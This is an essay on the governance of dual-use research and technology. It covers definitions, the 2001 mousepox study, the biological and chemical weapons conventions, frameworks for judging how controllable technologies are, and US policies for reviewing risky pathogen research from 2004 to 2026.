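# Dual-Use Governance: Classifying, Reviewing and Controlling Technologies with Civilian and Military Uses

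## What makes research dual-use

Research is dual-use when its results have civilian uses and can also serve armies, weapons programmes or terrorists. The term also covers technology, materials and equipment. Nuclear fission is used in power stations and bombs. Industrial ammonia synthesis provided cheap fertiliser for farmers and explosives for Germany in the First World War. Night-vision devices help firefighters and wildlife photographers as well as infantry. Governments, research institutions and companies have tried to manage the overlap with treaties, export licences, funding conditions, safety committees and codes of conduct. These controls all depend on what counts as dual-use, and the term has had at least three meanings.

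### Three meanings

In 2009, the philosopher Michael Selgelid distinguished three senses of "dual-use". In the original sense, a technology is dual-use if it has both civilian and military applications. In a broader sense that came later, it is dual-use if it can be used for both good and bad purposes. A narrower version of this sense requires that the bad purposes involve weapons, usually weapons of mass destruction such as nuclear, chemical and biological arms.

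In its civilian-and-military sense, "dual-use" is a neutral term. Governments have often sought such technology because the same spending can equip both their forces and their industry. The US Department of Defense developed the Global Positioning System for military use, and drivers worldwide now navigate by it. Civilian skills can also have military uses. German makers of wind-up toys knew how to mass-produce small, reliable clockwork motors, and during the world wars that skill went into fuzes for shells and bombs. Dual-use technology becomes a concern when the buyer is an adversary. A government that would never sell a rival a ballistic missile may have firms eager to sell it rocket engines for launching satellites. The rival could use those engines for either purpose.

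Defining "dual-use" as having both good and bad uses requires a moral judgement and covers far too much. Selgelid gives the example of the machete, which farmers use to clear fields and killers used to commit genocide in Rwanda in 1994. Paper also qualifies, because an arsonist can use it to set fire to a building. Nearly every object and every piece of knowledge is dual-use under this definition, so a regulator could not use it to decide, for example, whether to inspect a virus laboratory before a hardware shop.

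The weapons sense of "dual-use" separates cases by how bad the worst outcome would be. The words "of concern" do the same in "dual-use research of concern". Rappert and Selgelid (2013) explain in *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics* that this phrase refers to work whose malicious use could be catastrophic. Selgelid places the weapons sense where the other two senses overlap, but this is only roughly right, because a terrorist who releases a disease uses it as a weapon but not for a military purpose. Somebody still has to judge how bad the outcome would be, how likely it is and how much the research would help a person trying to cause it. The microbiologists Imperiale and Casadevall (2015) concluded in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern* that the term "dual-use research of concern" had failed at its main purpose, which was to clearly identify research that might need extra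 scrutiny. Export officials mostly use the civilian-and-military sense of "dual-use", while life scientists usually have weapons or mass harm in mind, so the two groups can misunderstand each other.

### The dual-use dilemma

Imperiale and Casadevall trace the expression "dual use dilemma" to a 2004 report by the US National Research Council, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*. The dilemma arises because the same result is both useful and dangerous. A paper on how a virus evades a vaccine reaches would-be attackers as well as vaccine designers, whereas an army can scrap its nuclear warheads without shutting down nuclear power stations.

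The dilemma for scientists is what to study and publish, and for governments it is how closely to supervise that work. Light supervision speeds up useful discoveries but lets dangerous ones through, while heavy supervision slows both. Rappert and Selgelid ask whether a journal should publish a paper that has a good chance of greatly improving human wellbeing and a small chance of causing a disaster. People who agree on all the facts of such a case can still give opposite answers because they disagree about how to weigh a remote catastrophe against a probable benefit.

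### The mousepox study

The case that brought dual-use research to policymakers' attention in 2001 began as pest control. Mice periodically overrun parts of Australia, and Ron Jackson, Ian Ramshaw and their colleagues wanted a virus that would make the mice infertile. They genetically altered mousepox, a virus that infects mice. The altered virus killed even mice that were naturally resistant to mousepox or had been vaccinated against the ordinary virus.

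The team had followed the proper review process. The Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research Module 4.0*, a set of teaching materials from a US science-policy group, describes how they took their proposal first to the biosafety committee of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and then to a government committee on genetic manipulation. They said the work could produce a lethal virus, but that this was unlikely because earlier test mice had resisted mousepox. According to Jackson, neither committee raised anything beyond routine containment. The CSIRO committee looked at risks to humans and the environment, but the possibility that someone else might later misuse the finding did not come up.

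People worried because mousepox is a close relative of smallpox, which killed more people in the twentieth century than war did. Health authorities stopped routine vaccination after eradicating the disease in 1980, so a large share of the world's population has no immunity. In 2001 there was no drug against smallpox, so doctors would have relied entirely on the vaccine. If a similar change to the smallpox virus had a similar effect, the vaccine might not work.

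The finding concerned mice, and it was a guess that it would apply to a human disease. An attacker would also need the smallpox virus, which officially exists in only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia. There were fears that samples had leaked from the old Soviet weapons programme, but what governments know about that is secret. Selgelid concluded that the Australian scientists, however conscientious, had no way to work out how dangerous their own paper was.

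They consulted others before publishing. Donald Henderson, who had led the global campaign against smallpox, and Frank Fenner, another leading authority on the disease, saw no reason to suppress the work. The head of CSIRO contacted the Australian government, which did not object. Accounts differ on its reasons. The Federation of American Scientists stresses that officials found no breach of the biological weapons treaty. According to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, the government gave much weight to the possibility that another group might make the same kind of change to a contagious virus without realising the possible consequences. On that reasoning, the paper would serve as a warning, and withholding it would also be dangerous.

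The *Journal of Virology* published the study in February 2001. It had run comparable papers in 1996 and 1998 and expected no trouble. But *New Scientist* magazine timed a story to coincide with publication, and Jackson thought it sensationalised the link to weapons. Some scientists complained that the team had shown terrorists how to defeat the smallpox vaccine. In October, somebody sent letters containing anthrax to US senators and media figures; *Dual-use decision making* gives the toll as 22 people infected and five dead. The mousepox story resurfaced, although the two events were unrelated. A spokesman for Porton Down, the British biodefence laboratory, said that telling scientists the full potential of their discoveries inevitably risks alerting the unscrupulous as well. The same dispute arose when American researchers synthesised polio virus and reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus.

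The mousepox study also shows how much the definitions can differ. It was an agricultural project with no military customer, so it hardly fits the civilian-and-military sense of dual-use, yet it is the standard example of the weapons sense.

### Two treaties and a test of purpose

None of this was illegal under international law, because of how the two main treaties define a weapon. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972, came into force in 1975 and was the first multilateral treaty to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction, according to the UN disarmament office (UNODA, *Biological Weapons Convention*). It now binds 189 countries (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*). The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993 and has 193 members.

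*Putting Teeth in the Biological Weapons Convention*, in Issues in Science and Technology, explains that the materials and equipment for making biological weapons also have legitimate commercial and medical uses. A ban on anthrax bacteria, for example, would stop work on anthrax vaccines. The convention therefore does not list forbidden germs. Under Article I, states promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep any biological agent or toxin whose type or quantity has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes" (prophylactic means preventing disease). The lawyer Bakhtiyar Tuzmukhamedov (2021), in *Convention on the Prohibition of … Bacteriological (Biological) and Toxin Weapons*, calls this a "type/quantity/purpose" test. A few vials of anthrax bacteria in a vaccine laboratory would pass, but tonnes with no medical programme to explain them would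 not. Article I separately bans weapons and delivery equipment designed to use such agents for hostile purposes.

The chemical treaty likewise starts from prohibition and makes exceptions based on purpose, but more explicitly. Under the legal definition published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the treaty, every toxic chemical and every ingredient for making one is a chemical weapon unless somebody intends it for a permitted purpose and holds it in types and quantities that match. The permitted purposes are peaceful activities such as industry, farming, medicine and research; protection against toxic chemicals; military uses that do not depend on toxicity; and law enforcement, including riot control.

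Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion, and the Harvard Sussex Program's *The CBW Conventions Bulletin* (1998) attributes it to both treaties. Chlorine is a clear example. Industry uses more than 55 million tonnes of it a year, according to *What is a chemical weapon?*, a post on the disarmament blog The Trench. Chlorine is on none of the chemical treaty's lists, but anyone who releases it to kill people has used a chemical weapon.

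The criterion also covers substances that the drafters left out. In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, tried to kill Sergei Skripal, a former Russian agent, with a Novichok nerve agent. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) explains that Western governments had known about these agents by the 1990s but kept them off the treaty's schedules, partly for fear of advertising them. The attack still violated the treaty because the ban depends on a chemical's purpose, not on whether it is listed. The schedules determine which chemicals a state must declare and open to inspection. When members added Novichok agents to the strictest schedule in November 2019, they changed the reporting requirements but not the ban on using these agents as weapons.

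The biological treaty has the rule but no inspectors. Tuzmukhamedov notes that negotiations on a protocol for checking compliance failed, which leaves states to consult each other or take a complaint to the UN Security Council. States have agreed since 1986 to exchange information about their laboratories and defence programmes, but no independent body checks it. The lack of inspections matters most for biodefence. Detectors, filters and masks are plainly defensive, but "threat assessment", in which a government explores what an enemy's weapon might be able to do, can look much like weapons development. *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent* describes a wide grey area between permitted defence and forbidden offence. Without inspections, other states have little more than a government's word that its work is defensive. Proposals to strengthen the treaty are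 still under discussion, and Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, wants them to cover threats to agriculture and equipment as well as risks that AI makes possible.

Inspectors would not have changed the outcome for mousepox, however. A test of purpose applies to the person who holds the agent, and the Australian team's purpose was to control mice. People feared that somebody else would later use the research to cause harm. That person's work would fall under the ban, but the original research would stay legal. Under Article III of the biological treaty, states promise not to assist others in any way to acquire such weapons. Stretching that promise to cover open publication would catch a great deal of ordinary microbiology, which is the machete problem again. It would also be in tension with Article X, which commits the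 same states to the fullest possible exchange of scientific information for peaceful purposes. Selgelid knew of nobody who had argued that the mousepox, polio or influenza studies broke either treaty. Critics objected that the work was dangerous, but both treaties allow dangerous work with a peaceful purpose.

### Where control can act

Restraint on such work has to come from the people who handle it on its way into the world. Rappert and Selgelid count among them individual scientists, their institutions and professional societies, publishers, national governments and international bodies such as the World Health Organization. Their decisions, and those of the companies that supply them, fall at six points:

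- the idea, when a scientist decides whether to pursue a question at all;
- funding, when a ministry, foundation or company decides whether to pay, and on what conditions;
- the laboratory, when an institution reviews the project and sets precautions;
- publication, when authors, editors and sometimes officials decide how much detail to print;
- purchase, when a supplier of DNA, chemicals or equipment decides whether to fill an order;
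- export, when a government decides whether goods, software or technical knowledge may leave the country.

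## Why some technologies are harder to control than others

The chemical and biological weapons treaties both define what they ban by its intended purpose, and both cover technologies with large civilian industries, yet only the chemical treaty has inspectors. Control of other dual-use technologies has also been uneven. Governments have agreed limits on warships, combat aircraft and long-range missiles, but the United States and the Soviet Union failed in three attempts between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons.

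Two schemes help to explain why some technologies are harder to control than others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe (2023) ask which technologies rival governments can limit by agreement. A scheme by Jonathan Tucker, a specialist in chemical and biological weapons, was meant to help officials decide which new technologies most need controls, and whether to use laws, guidelines or professional norms.

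### What inspectors need to see, and what else they would learn

Each side in an arms control agreement wants enough information to catch the other cheating. But the information that proves compliance can also show an enemy where to attack. Vaynman and Volpe treat these as separate problems, detection and disclosure, and argue that each depends on a different feature of the technology.

Detection depends on distinguishability, which is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It has four attributes:

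- physical properties: a battleship has heavy guns and armour that a cargo ship lacks, while a microbe looks the same in a hospital laboratory and a weapons laboratory;
- development pathway: whether the military version needs its own equipment and production methods;
- deployment: whether armed forces station and use the technology in a recognisably military way, as with missiles in underground silos;
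- speed of conversion: how fast someone could turn the civilian version into a weapon, since a slow conversion gives other states time to notice.

Disclosure depends on integration, which is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. Integration has two attributes, pervasiveness (the range of jobs the technology does) and marginal cost (what each extra unit costs). Cheaper technologies spread more widely. Nuclear technology is important but scores low on integration because it is expensive and does little besides deter enemies and generate electricity. Small drones score high because commercial competition made them cheap and people kept finding new uses for them. Vaynman and Volpe score military and civilian integration separately. Artillery, for example, has many military uses but hardly any civilian ones apart from setting off avalanches safely.

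If two rivals wanted to ban armed drones, each would want inspectors inside the other's factories, because armed and unarmed models can look alike and a civilian factory could secretly make both (low distinguishability). But drone technology also has other military and commercial uses (high integration), so the inspectors would learn about more than armed drones. They would see how the country could build its other military drones, which would help an enemy choose targets in a war, and they might pick up trade secrets about power systems for commercial models. The inspections needed to make the ban believable would therefore make it too dangerous to sign.

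A technology can be hard to control because its military use is difficult to detect from outside, or because inspections would reveal military secrets. States can usually work around one of these problems if the other is not severe. Rivals can count battleships from a distance, so they have less need to tour the shipyards, where they would learn a great deal. Inspectors have to enter a uranium enrichment plant to check whether it is making fuel for power stations or material for bombs, but they learn little there about the country's army.

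### Twenty-four weapons technologies

Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or delivery vehicles. Five of these changed category over time, which gives 29 episodes.

| Type of technology | Episodes | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, low integration | Long-range rockets from 1970; space technology 1957–1970 | Agreements on both |
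| Hard to distinguish, low integration | Nuclear; chemical; biotechnology 1915–1953; long-range rockets 1944–1970; firearms 1520–1840; hypersonic vehicles (very fast missiles) | Intrusive inspections for nuclear and chemical technology; a narrow ban on using biological weapons; no agreement on the rest |
| Easy to distinguish, high integration | Air defence; aeroplanes; helicopters; airships; armoured vehicles; artillery; explosives; cruise missiles; drones 1982–2006; firearms from 1840; lasers; machine guns; ships; railcars; submarines; torpedoes | Some limits on all 16, mostly with restricted inspections or none; for airships, railcars and torpedoes, victors imposed the limits on defeated powers |
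| Hard to distinguish, high integration (the "dead zone") | Biotechnology from 1953; cyber weapons; drones from 2006; motor vehicles; space technology from 1970 | One treaty, on biological weapons, with no means of verification |

Technologies that changed category provide the best evidence, because the same two rivals were negotiating before and after the change. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its missiles and its space programme, so the Americans asked to inspect both. The Soviets refused and the talks failed. Over the next few years the two kinds of rocket became more different. Space launchers became larger and still flew from well-known sites, while missiles went into silos. By the arms talks of the 1970s the Americans had stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed limits. Other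 scholars credit better spy satellites for this change. Vaynman and Volpe reply that a 1971 American intelligence estimate attributed the clearer picture to differences between the rockets. But satellites still had to photograph the silos, so the two explanations are hard to separate completely.

Space technology became harder to control over time. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 has no provisions for verification, because American officials trusted their own intelligence services to recognise a weapon in orbit. During the 1970s, spacecraft became better at manoeuvring close to one another, and a craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. The Soviets wanted a ban on anti-satellite systems to include the American Space Shuttle. The Americans refused, but struggled to find a way to prove that the shuttle was harmless. By then satellites were also guiding conventional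 forces and serving commercial shipping. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a full ban on anti-satellite systems, because systems built for other missions had anti-satellite abilities, and that inspections could reveal an unacceptable amount of information.

Inspections succeeded for nuclear plants but not for spacecraft. In 1967 West German officials feared that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from their civilian reactors. They raised no wider military concern and saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb. States also limited what inspectors could see of conventional forces. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 relied on each country's own intelligence, and the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe restricted when and where inspectors could go.

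Vaynman and Volpe count 23 of the 29 episodes as strong support for their theory, one as moderate support and five as neutral, but some of that support is weaker than it looks. They explain in their online appendix that they left out components and production equipment, such as semiconductors and industrial machinery. Nearly all of these would have fallen in the dead zone, and no state has seriously tried to limit them because there is little to gain. Including them would have overstated the support for the theory. The same objection seems to apply to motor vehicles, which remain in the dataset as strong support although the table lists no failed talks about them.

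Biotechnology since 1953, the dead zone's one exception, has the same scores as chemical technology. In both, military uses are hard to distinguish from civilian ones, military integration is low and civilian integration is high. Yet Vaynman and Volpe put biotechnology in the dead zone and chemicals in the group where inspections can work. They decided this by studying whether military or commercial worries had mattered more in each set of negotiations. This is a reasonable way to explain the past, but a diplomat in 1968 could not have predicted from the scores alone which of the two treaties would include inspections.

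### Tucker's two scores

Tucker set out his framework in *Innovation, Dual Use, and Security* (MIT Press, 2012), which he edited. He thought earlier assessments had focused too much on materials and equipment, when much of the risk in biology and chemistry now comes from skills and information. *Managing the Security Risks of Emerging Technologies*, Michael Moodie's review of the book for the Arms Control Association, describes the framework's criteria, each of which experts rate high, medium or low.

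Four criteria measure the risk of misuse: accessibility (how easily someone could get the technology), ease of misuse (how little skill they would need to do harm with it), the magnitude of the potential harm, and its imminence (how soon misuse could happen).

Another five measure governability, or how well the technology lends itself to control:

- embodiment: whether it consists mainly of hardware, which officials can count and license, or of information, which anyone can copy;
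- maturity: how far its development has gone;
- convergence: how many scientific disciplines it combines, and so how many professional communities a rule has to reach;
- rate of advance: how quickly it changes, and so how soon a rule goes out of date;
- international diffusion: how many countries already have it.

Maturity is a difficult factor to account for. Tucker accepted that nobody can predict a technology's misuse with much confidence early in its life, but Moodie points out that this is also when controls could do the most good.

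Scoring misuse risk and governability separately keeps officials from assuming that a dangerous technology must be controllable. A technology with a low risk of misuse may need only continued monitoring. For the others, officials combine hard law (binding statutes and regulations), soft law (voluntary guidelines and codes of conduct) and informal measures such as professional norms, and weigh the costs of the package against its benefits. In the closing chapter, Tucker and his co-author Kirk Bansak say that the benefits of formal regulation are more likely to justify its costs when a technology is highly governable. When a technology is less governable, officials have to rely more on soft law and norms.

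The book applies the framework to 14 current technologies. Only chemical microprocess devices, miniature reactors that make chemicals with unusual precision, scored high on both measures, which made them the top priority for new controls. Five others, including protein engineering and the synthesis of viral genomes, had a mix of high and medium scores. At the other extreme is research that could alter how a victim's immune system responds to infection. Robert Hunt Sprinkle's 2013 review, also titled *Innovation, Dual use, and Security*, found no more promising point of control there than "professional honor".

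The last step is the weak part of the framework. Moodie complains that the book repeatedly calls for tailored packages of measures but gives almost no guidance on what to put in them.

### Four examples under both schemes

Vaynman and Volpe place modern long-range rockets in the group they consider easiest to control. Tucker designed his criteria for biology and chemistry, but they fit a long-range missile well enough. A missile could do enormous harm, but few states could afford to build one. It is highly governable because it is a large piece of hardware based on mature technology. Both schemes favor binding law, and states have signed missile treaties and coordinated their export controls.

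A **fermenter** is a tank for growing microbes, and it may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents (Daley, *Proving the Negative*, 2026). For Vaynman and Volpe it belongs to the dead zone. On Tucker's scale it is easy to obtain and could contribute to very great harm, though Elisa Harris, in *Concluding Observations*, stresses that making a weapons-grade agent and spreading it effectively are much harder than people generally believe. Its governability is middling, because it is mature hardware but breweries and drug companies everywhere own one. The two schemes therefore give different advice. A treaty that sent inspectors to every fermenter would be hopeless, but a government can still require a licence to export a large one, since this does not require a rival to open its factories. The Australia Group, a set of countries that coordinate controls on biological and chemical goods, includes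 fermenters on its list.

A nanoscale sensor, such as a chip with working parts less than 100 nanometres across that detects traces of a toxic gas, could protect factory workers or soldiers, and nothing about the chip would show which. Vaynman and Volpe exclude sensors from their dataset because a sensor improves a weapon without being one, but by their criteria the chip would fall in the dead zone, as semiconductors do. Under Tucker's framework it would probably get a low score for misuse and need only monitoring, because a gas detector does little harm by itself. A sensor that guides munitions would score higher, so it makes little sense to score "nanoscale sensors" as a single technology.

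**A DNA synthesiser** makes strands of DNA to order from a digital sequence. It too falls outside Vaynman and Volpe's dataset, because it is production equipment, and would also land in the dead zone. According to *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era*, DNA synthesis was once confined to elite facilities and is now spreading through commercial platforms and academic laboratories. Its misuse score is much higher than the sensor's, since the synthesis of viral genomes was in Tucker's second tier of priorities. Governability is hard to score because the machine is hardware and the sequence is information, and one contributor to Tucker's book objected that DNA itself is both. Rules for the companies that sell synthetic DNA look more promising than an arms control treaty, and Harris reports that two industry associations have committed to screening orders.

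Vaynman and Volpe put the sensor and the synthesiser in the same group because they score how hard a technology is to control but not how much harm it could do. Tucker scores the harm, but his framework does little to assess whether rival states would trust each other to keep an agreement.

### Would two scorers agree?

Vaynman and Volpe developed the theory, coded the cases and judged how well the cases fitted it. They publish their codebook, so others can repeat the coding, but coders must weigh the attributes by their importance in each case. Two careful coders could therefore disagree about a technology that looks different from its military version but can be converted to military use quickly.

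In Tucker's project, specialists wrote the case studies and the team discussed the ratings. Moodie thinks this makes the results more trustworthy, but still asks whether another equally expert group would have reached the same ones. The answer matters because Tucker and Bansak wanted a new body, perhaps in the Executive Office of the President, to use the framework to set national priorities.

The InterAcademy Partnership's *Assessing the Potential Biosecurity Risks and Benefits of Advances in Science* (2019) describes a one-day meeting in Geneva at which 30 experts from 17 countries assessed two invented cases. In one, vaccine research accidentally produced an animal virus that could spread between people. In the other, scientists engineered a gut bacterium to treat a hospital infection. The participants used Tucker's criteria and a separate framework from the US National Academies, and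 they worried more about the virus under both. This agreement is encouraging, but the cases were so different that almost any sensible method would have ranked them the same way. Participants also read some criteria differently. Some pictured a large, well-funded laboratory misusing the technology, while others pictured a small group with few resources. Discussion quickly exposed these differences, which may be the best argument for using such frameworks.

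People can also choose the same rating on a scale but mean different probabilities. *Dual-use decision making* quotes a suggestion by Seumas Miller and Michael Selgelid for crudely measuring the danger of research by multiplying its probability, rated low, medium or high, by the harm it would do. But "low" could mean one chance in a hundred or one in a million. For an accident that would kill a million people, the first gives 10,000 expected deaths and the second gives one.

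Tucker also left intent out of his framework. He assumed that somebody wants to misuse the technology, because he thought guesses about motives, especially those of terrorists, would rest on too little evidence. Moodie finds this odd, since one of the book's own case studies concerns Amiton, a British insecticide that became the basis of a nerve agent only because a network of officials and scientists deliberately moved it from civilian to military work.

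### Why the biological weapons treaty has no inspectors

Technology explains much of the treaty's lack of verification. The drafters recognised that effective inspections would have to reach into laboratories and companies around the world. They deliberately left verification out, partly for this reason and partly because the Soviet Union would not have accepted on-site inspection. The Soviet Union went on to break the treaty in ways that other states found hard to detect, and Vaynman and Volpe wonder whether no treaty would have been better. They concede that technology may not explain why governments signed without pressing harder for inspections. Leaders may have needed an agreement for political reasons or misjudged Soviet intentions.

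A later attempt to add declarations and on-site inspections collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected a draft protocol, according to *80 questions for UK biological security*. American officials could point to dual-use equipment almost everywhere in the world. But Harris records that the US biotechnology and pharmaceutical industries opposed on-site inspections, and Daley lists disputes over biodefence and export controls among the causes. With the same technology, a different government, or one facing a weaker industry lobby, might have accepted the draft.

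The decision about how much verification is enough is political. Daley gives the example of the nuclear test ban talks of early 1963, when Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but no seismologist had shown that three inspections were too few and seven were enough. The two governments differed on how much doubt they would accept, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

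The chemical industry also disliked the idea of inspections, but governments persuaded it to accept them. Chemical companies were already heavily regulated at home, and by the 1990s their technology was old and widespread enough that inspectors would learn few valuable secrets. Biotechnology companies were protecting much newer discoveries, so the same argument was harder to make to them.

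## How life-science research is classified as dangerous

The biological weapons treaty has no inspectors, so each country decides which peaceful experiments need extra checks. The United States has written the most detailed rules, and its advisers and officials produced six successive tests for identifying such experiments between 2004 and 2026. All six consider the organism, the change an experiment might make to it, and the harm that could follow. It is easy to check whether an organism is on a list, but experts often disagree when predicting the harm.

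### Seven experiments of concern

The first test came from *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, the 2004 National Research Council report. It is usually called the Fink report after the geneticist Gerald Fink, who led the committee. The committee wanted experts to review seven kinds of "experiments of concern", namely those that would:

- show how to make a human or animal vaccine ineffective;
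- make a microbe resistant to useful antibiotics or antiviral drugs;
- make a microbe more harmful, or make a harmless one cause disease;
- make a microbe spread more easily;
- change which species it can infect;
- help it escape diagnosis or detection;
- help somebody turn a microbe or toxin into a weapon.

Any one of these categories was enough, whatever the microbe. They were easy to understand, but they did not distinguish a change to a mild infection from the same change to a deadly one.

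The report led the government to set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB). In draft criteria, NSABB (2006) defined "dual use research of concern" (DURC) as research that experts could reasonably anticipate would yield knowledge, products or technologies that others could "directly" misapply to threaten public health, agriculture, animals, plants, the environment or equipment. The word "directly" seems meant to exclude findings that an attacker would have to develop much further.

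The board kept a list of seven effects, but only as signs that a project deserved careful thought. It dropped weaponisation as a separate item and added two others: making a population more susceptible to a disease, and creating a new pathogen or reviving an eradicated or extinct one. It also made an exception for experiments that weaken immunity or a vaccine if they have a clinical or agricultural justification.

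### Fifteen agents and seven effects

The US government adopted a version of these criteria in March 2012, during a dispute over bird flu. The H5N1 strain had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread between people. Two research teams altered it so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to study human flu. Epstein (2025) writes in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that the controversy showed that the country had no general policy on such work.

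Under the 2012 policy, a project counted as DURC if it met three conditions:

1. It used one of 15 listed agents and toxins, among them H5N1, anthrax bacteria, Ebola virus and foot-and-mouth disease virus.
2. Experts could reasonably anticipate that it would produce one of seven effects.
3. It met the board's definition of DURC, which now required a "significant threat with broad potential consequences".

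The 2012 policy applied to the federal agencies that fund research, and a 2014 policy extended the same definitions to the universities and institutes they fund. *Discerning dangerous gain of function* (Godbold, Sharkey and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the seven effects. These effects closely follow the NSABB's list, including the exception for justified vaccine work, but leave out the creation of an entirely new pathogen.

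Epstein calls this policy broader and shallower than the bird flu problem. It would have covered the ferret studies, but it also covered much other research, and it applied the same standard to research that might start a pandemic as to research with a far smaller worst case.

### Judging the pathogen that comes out

Officials next wrote special rules for research that could cause a pandemic, which at first applied to specific viruses. In 2013 the health department required extra review of projects expected to make H5N1 flu spread among mammals by respiratory droplets, and it added H7N9 after that strain killed people in China. In 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories, the government paused funding for some research on influenza, SARS and MERS.

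In 2016 the NSABB proposed a definition that did not name specific viruses, and the White House largely adopted it in January 2017. A "potential pandemic pathogen" was one likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to cause significant illness or death. It was "enhanced" if it resulted from making a pathogen more transmissible or more virulent (more able to cause disease). If experts could reasonably anticipate that a project would create, transfer or use such an enhanced pathogen, the funding department had to review it.

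This test depended on the pathogen at the end of the experiment, so work that began with an animal virus that had never infected a human could still be covered. A virus taken straight from nature did not count as enhanced, however dangerous it was. The 2017 policy also exempted surveillance and vaccine production, whereas the NSABB had said only that such work would not generally need the extra review.

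Epstein warns that "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen" is easy to misread as a pathogen that was already a pandemic threat and then became worse. Godbold and colleagues describe it that way in their summary of the policies.

### Two categories in 2024

In May 2024 the White House combined the earlier rules in the *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024), which divided risky research into two categories.

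Category 1 kept the three conditions of 2012 but widened each one. The list grew from 15 agents to more than 100, including all "select agents" (the pathogens and toxins that US laboratories need federal permission to hold) and most of the human pathogens that federal guidelines rank as the most dangerous. The seven effects became nine, and the exception for justified vaccine work disappeared. The definition of DURC dropped the word "directly" and now covered results that could be misused "with no, or only minor, modification". The threatened consequences no longer had to be "broad".

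Category 2 covered pandemic risks to people. The project had to involve, or be likely to produce, a pathogen that could spread uncontrollably and cause at least moderate disease. Experts also had to anticipate that the project would make the pathogen more transmissible, more virulent or better at evading immunity in humans, or would involve an extinct or previously enhanced pandemic pathogen. The result had to be a possible threat to public health, the health system or national security.

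The policy also defined "reasonably anticipated", a phrase officials had used since 2012. An outcome qualified if people with relevant expertise would expect it with "non-trivial likelihood". They did not need to be highly confident, but a technically possible outcome did not qualify if it was highly unlikely.

Researchers had a year to prepare for the policy, but on 5 May 2025, the day before it was due to take effect, President Trump issued an executive order that set it aside.

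### Seven outcomes in 2026

The order introduced the category "dangerous gain-of-function research" (DGOF). In biology, "gain of function" means any genetic change that gives an organism a new or stronger ability, and most such research concerns human genes. Godbold and colleagues found "gain of function" in 20,099 papers and judged that only 145 appeared to concern dangerous work.

The replacement for the 2024 rules, the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), bears the date 20 July. It has no list of agents. It covers any microbe, infectious material or biological toxin that can harm a living thing, spoil food, water or equipment, or damage natural resources. Research on such an agent is DGOF if it meets two conditions. First, it "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" at least one of these outcomes:

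- making the agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror organisms" (hypothetical life built from mirror-image molecules);
- disrupting a useful immune response or a vaccine;
- making the agent resist useful treatments or preventive measures, or escape detection;
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disperse;
- changing the species or tissues it can infect;
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
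- creating or reviving an eradicated or extinct agent.

Second, the research could have "significant negative societal consequences", which the policy defines as substantially negative effects on a critical area such as public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. Examples include a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system, and trade losses in an important farm commodity. Effects can add up across sectors, including tourism, hunting and fishing. An "information hazard", or harm from spreading knowledge, also counts. The definition contains no numbers, and defining "significant negative" as "substantially negative" clarifies little.

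Research that "could potentially" lead to one of the seven outcomes, with the same possible consequences, is "potential DGOF". The difference matters because federal money may not fund DGOF but may fund potential DGOF after an outside review. The policy does not define "substantial risk" or "could potentially". It does define "has the potential", in the same words that the 2024 policy used for "reasonably anticipated", but that phrase appears in the rules on when scientists must stop work and which institutions must set up a review body, not in either category's definition. Researchers therefore have three differently worded thresholds to apply.

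The policy also bars federal funding for any life-science research in a "country of concern", whatever the organism. Purely computational work is mostly exempt from its prohibitions.

### One vaccine study under six tests

Suppose a US university applies for federal money to study whether classical swine fever virus, which kills pigs but does not infect people, could escape the vaccine that farmers use against it. The scientists want to know whether the vaccine needs updating, and their plan includes work with an altered virus.

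| Test | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fink report, 2004 | Experiment of concern | It could show how to defeat an animal vaccine |
| NSABB criteria, 2006 | A matter of judgement | Reviewers must decide whether others could directly misapply the result |
| 2012 and 2014 policies | Not covered | The virus is not among the 15 agents |
| 2017 pandemic test | Not covered | Nobody expects the result to spread among people |
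| 2024 policy | Probably Category 1 | The virus is a select agent, and vaccine escape is a listed effect |
| 2026 policy | DGOF, potential DGOF or neither | It depends on the study's design and the likely economic damage |

The same study could be classified differently if it used another virus. Foot-and-mouth disease virus was among the 15 agents, so the 2012 policy would have applied. The scientists could have argued that improving a vaccine was an agricultural justification. But another of the seven effects, resistance to useful preventive treatments, had no such exception. The NSABB's draft had counted vaccines among those treatments, so the experiment could still have been covered. Bovine viral diarrhoea virus, a common cattle infection, is not a select agent, so Category 1 would not have covered it even in 2024. It does count as a biological agent under the 2026 policy, and only the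 test of societal consequences could exclude the study.

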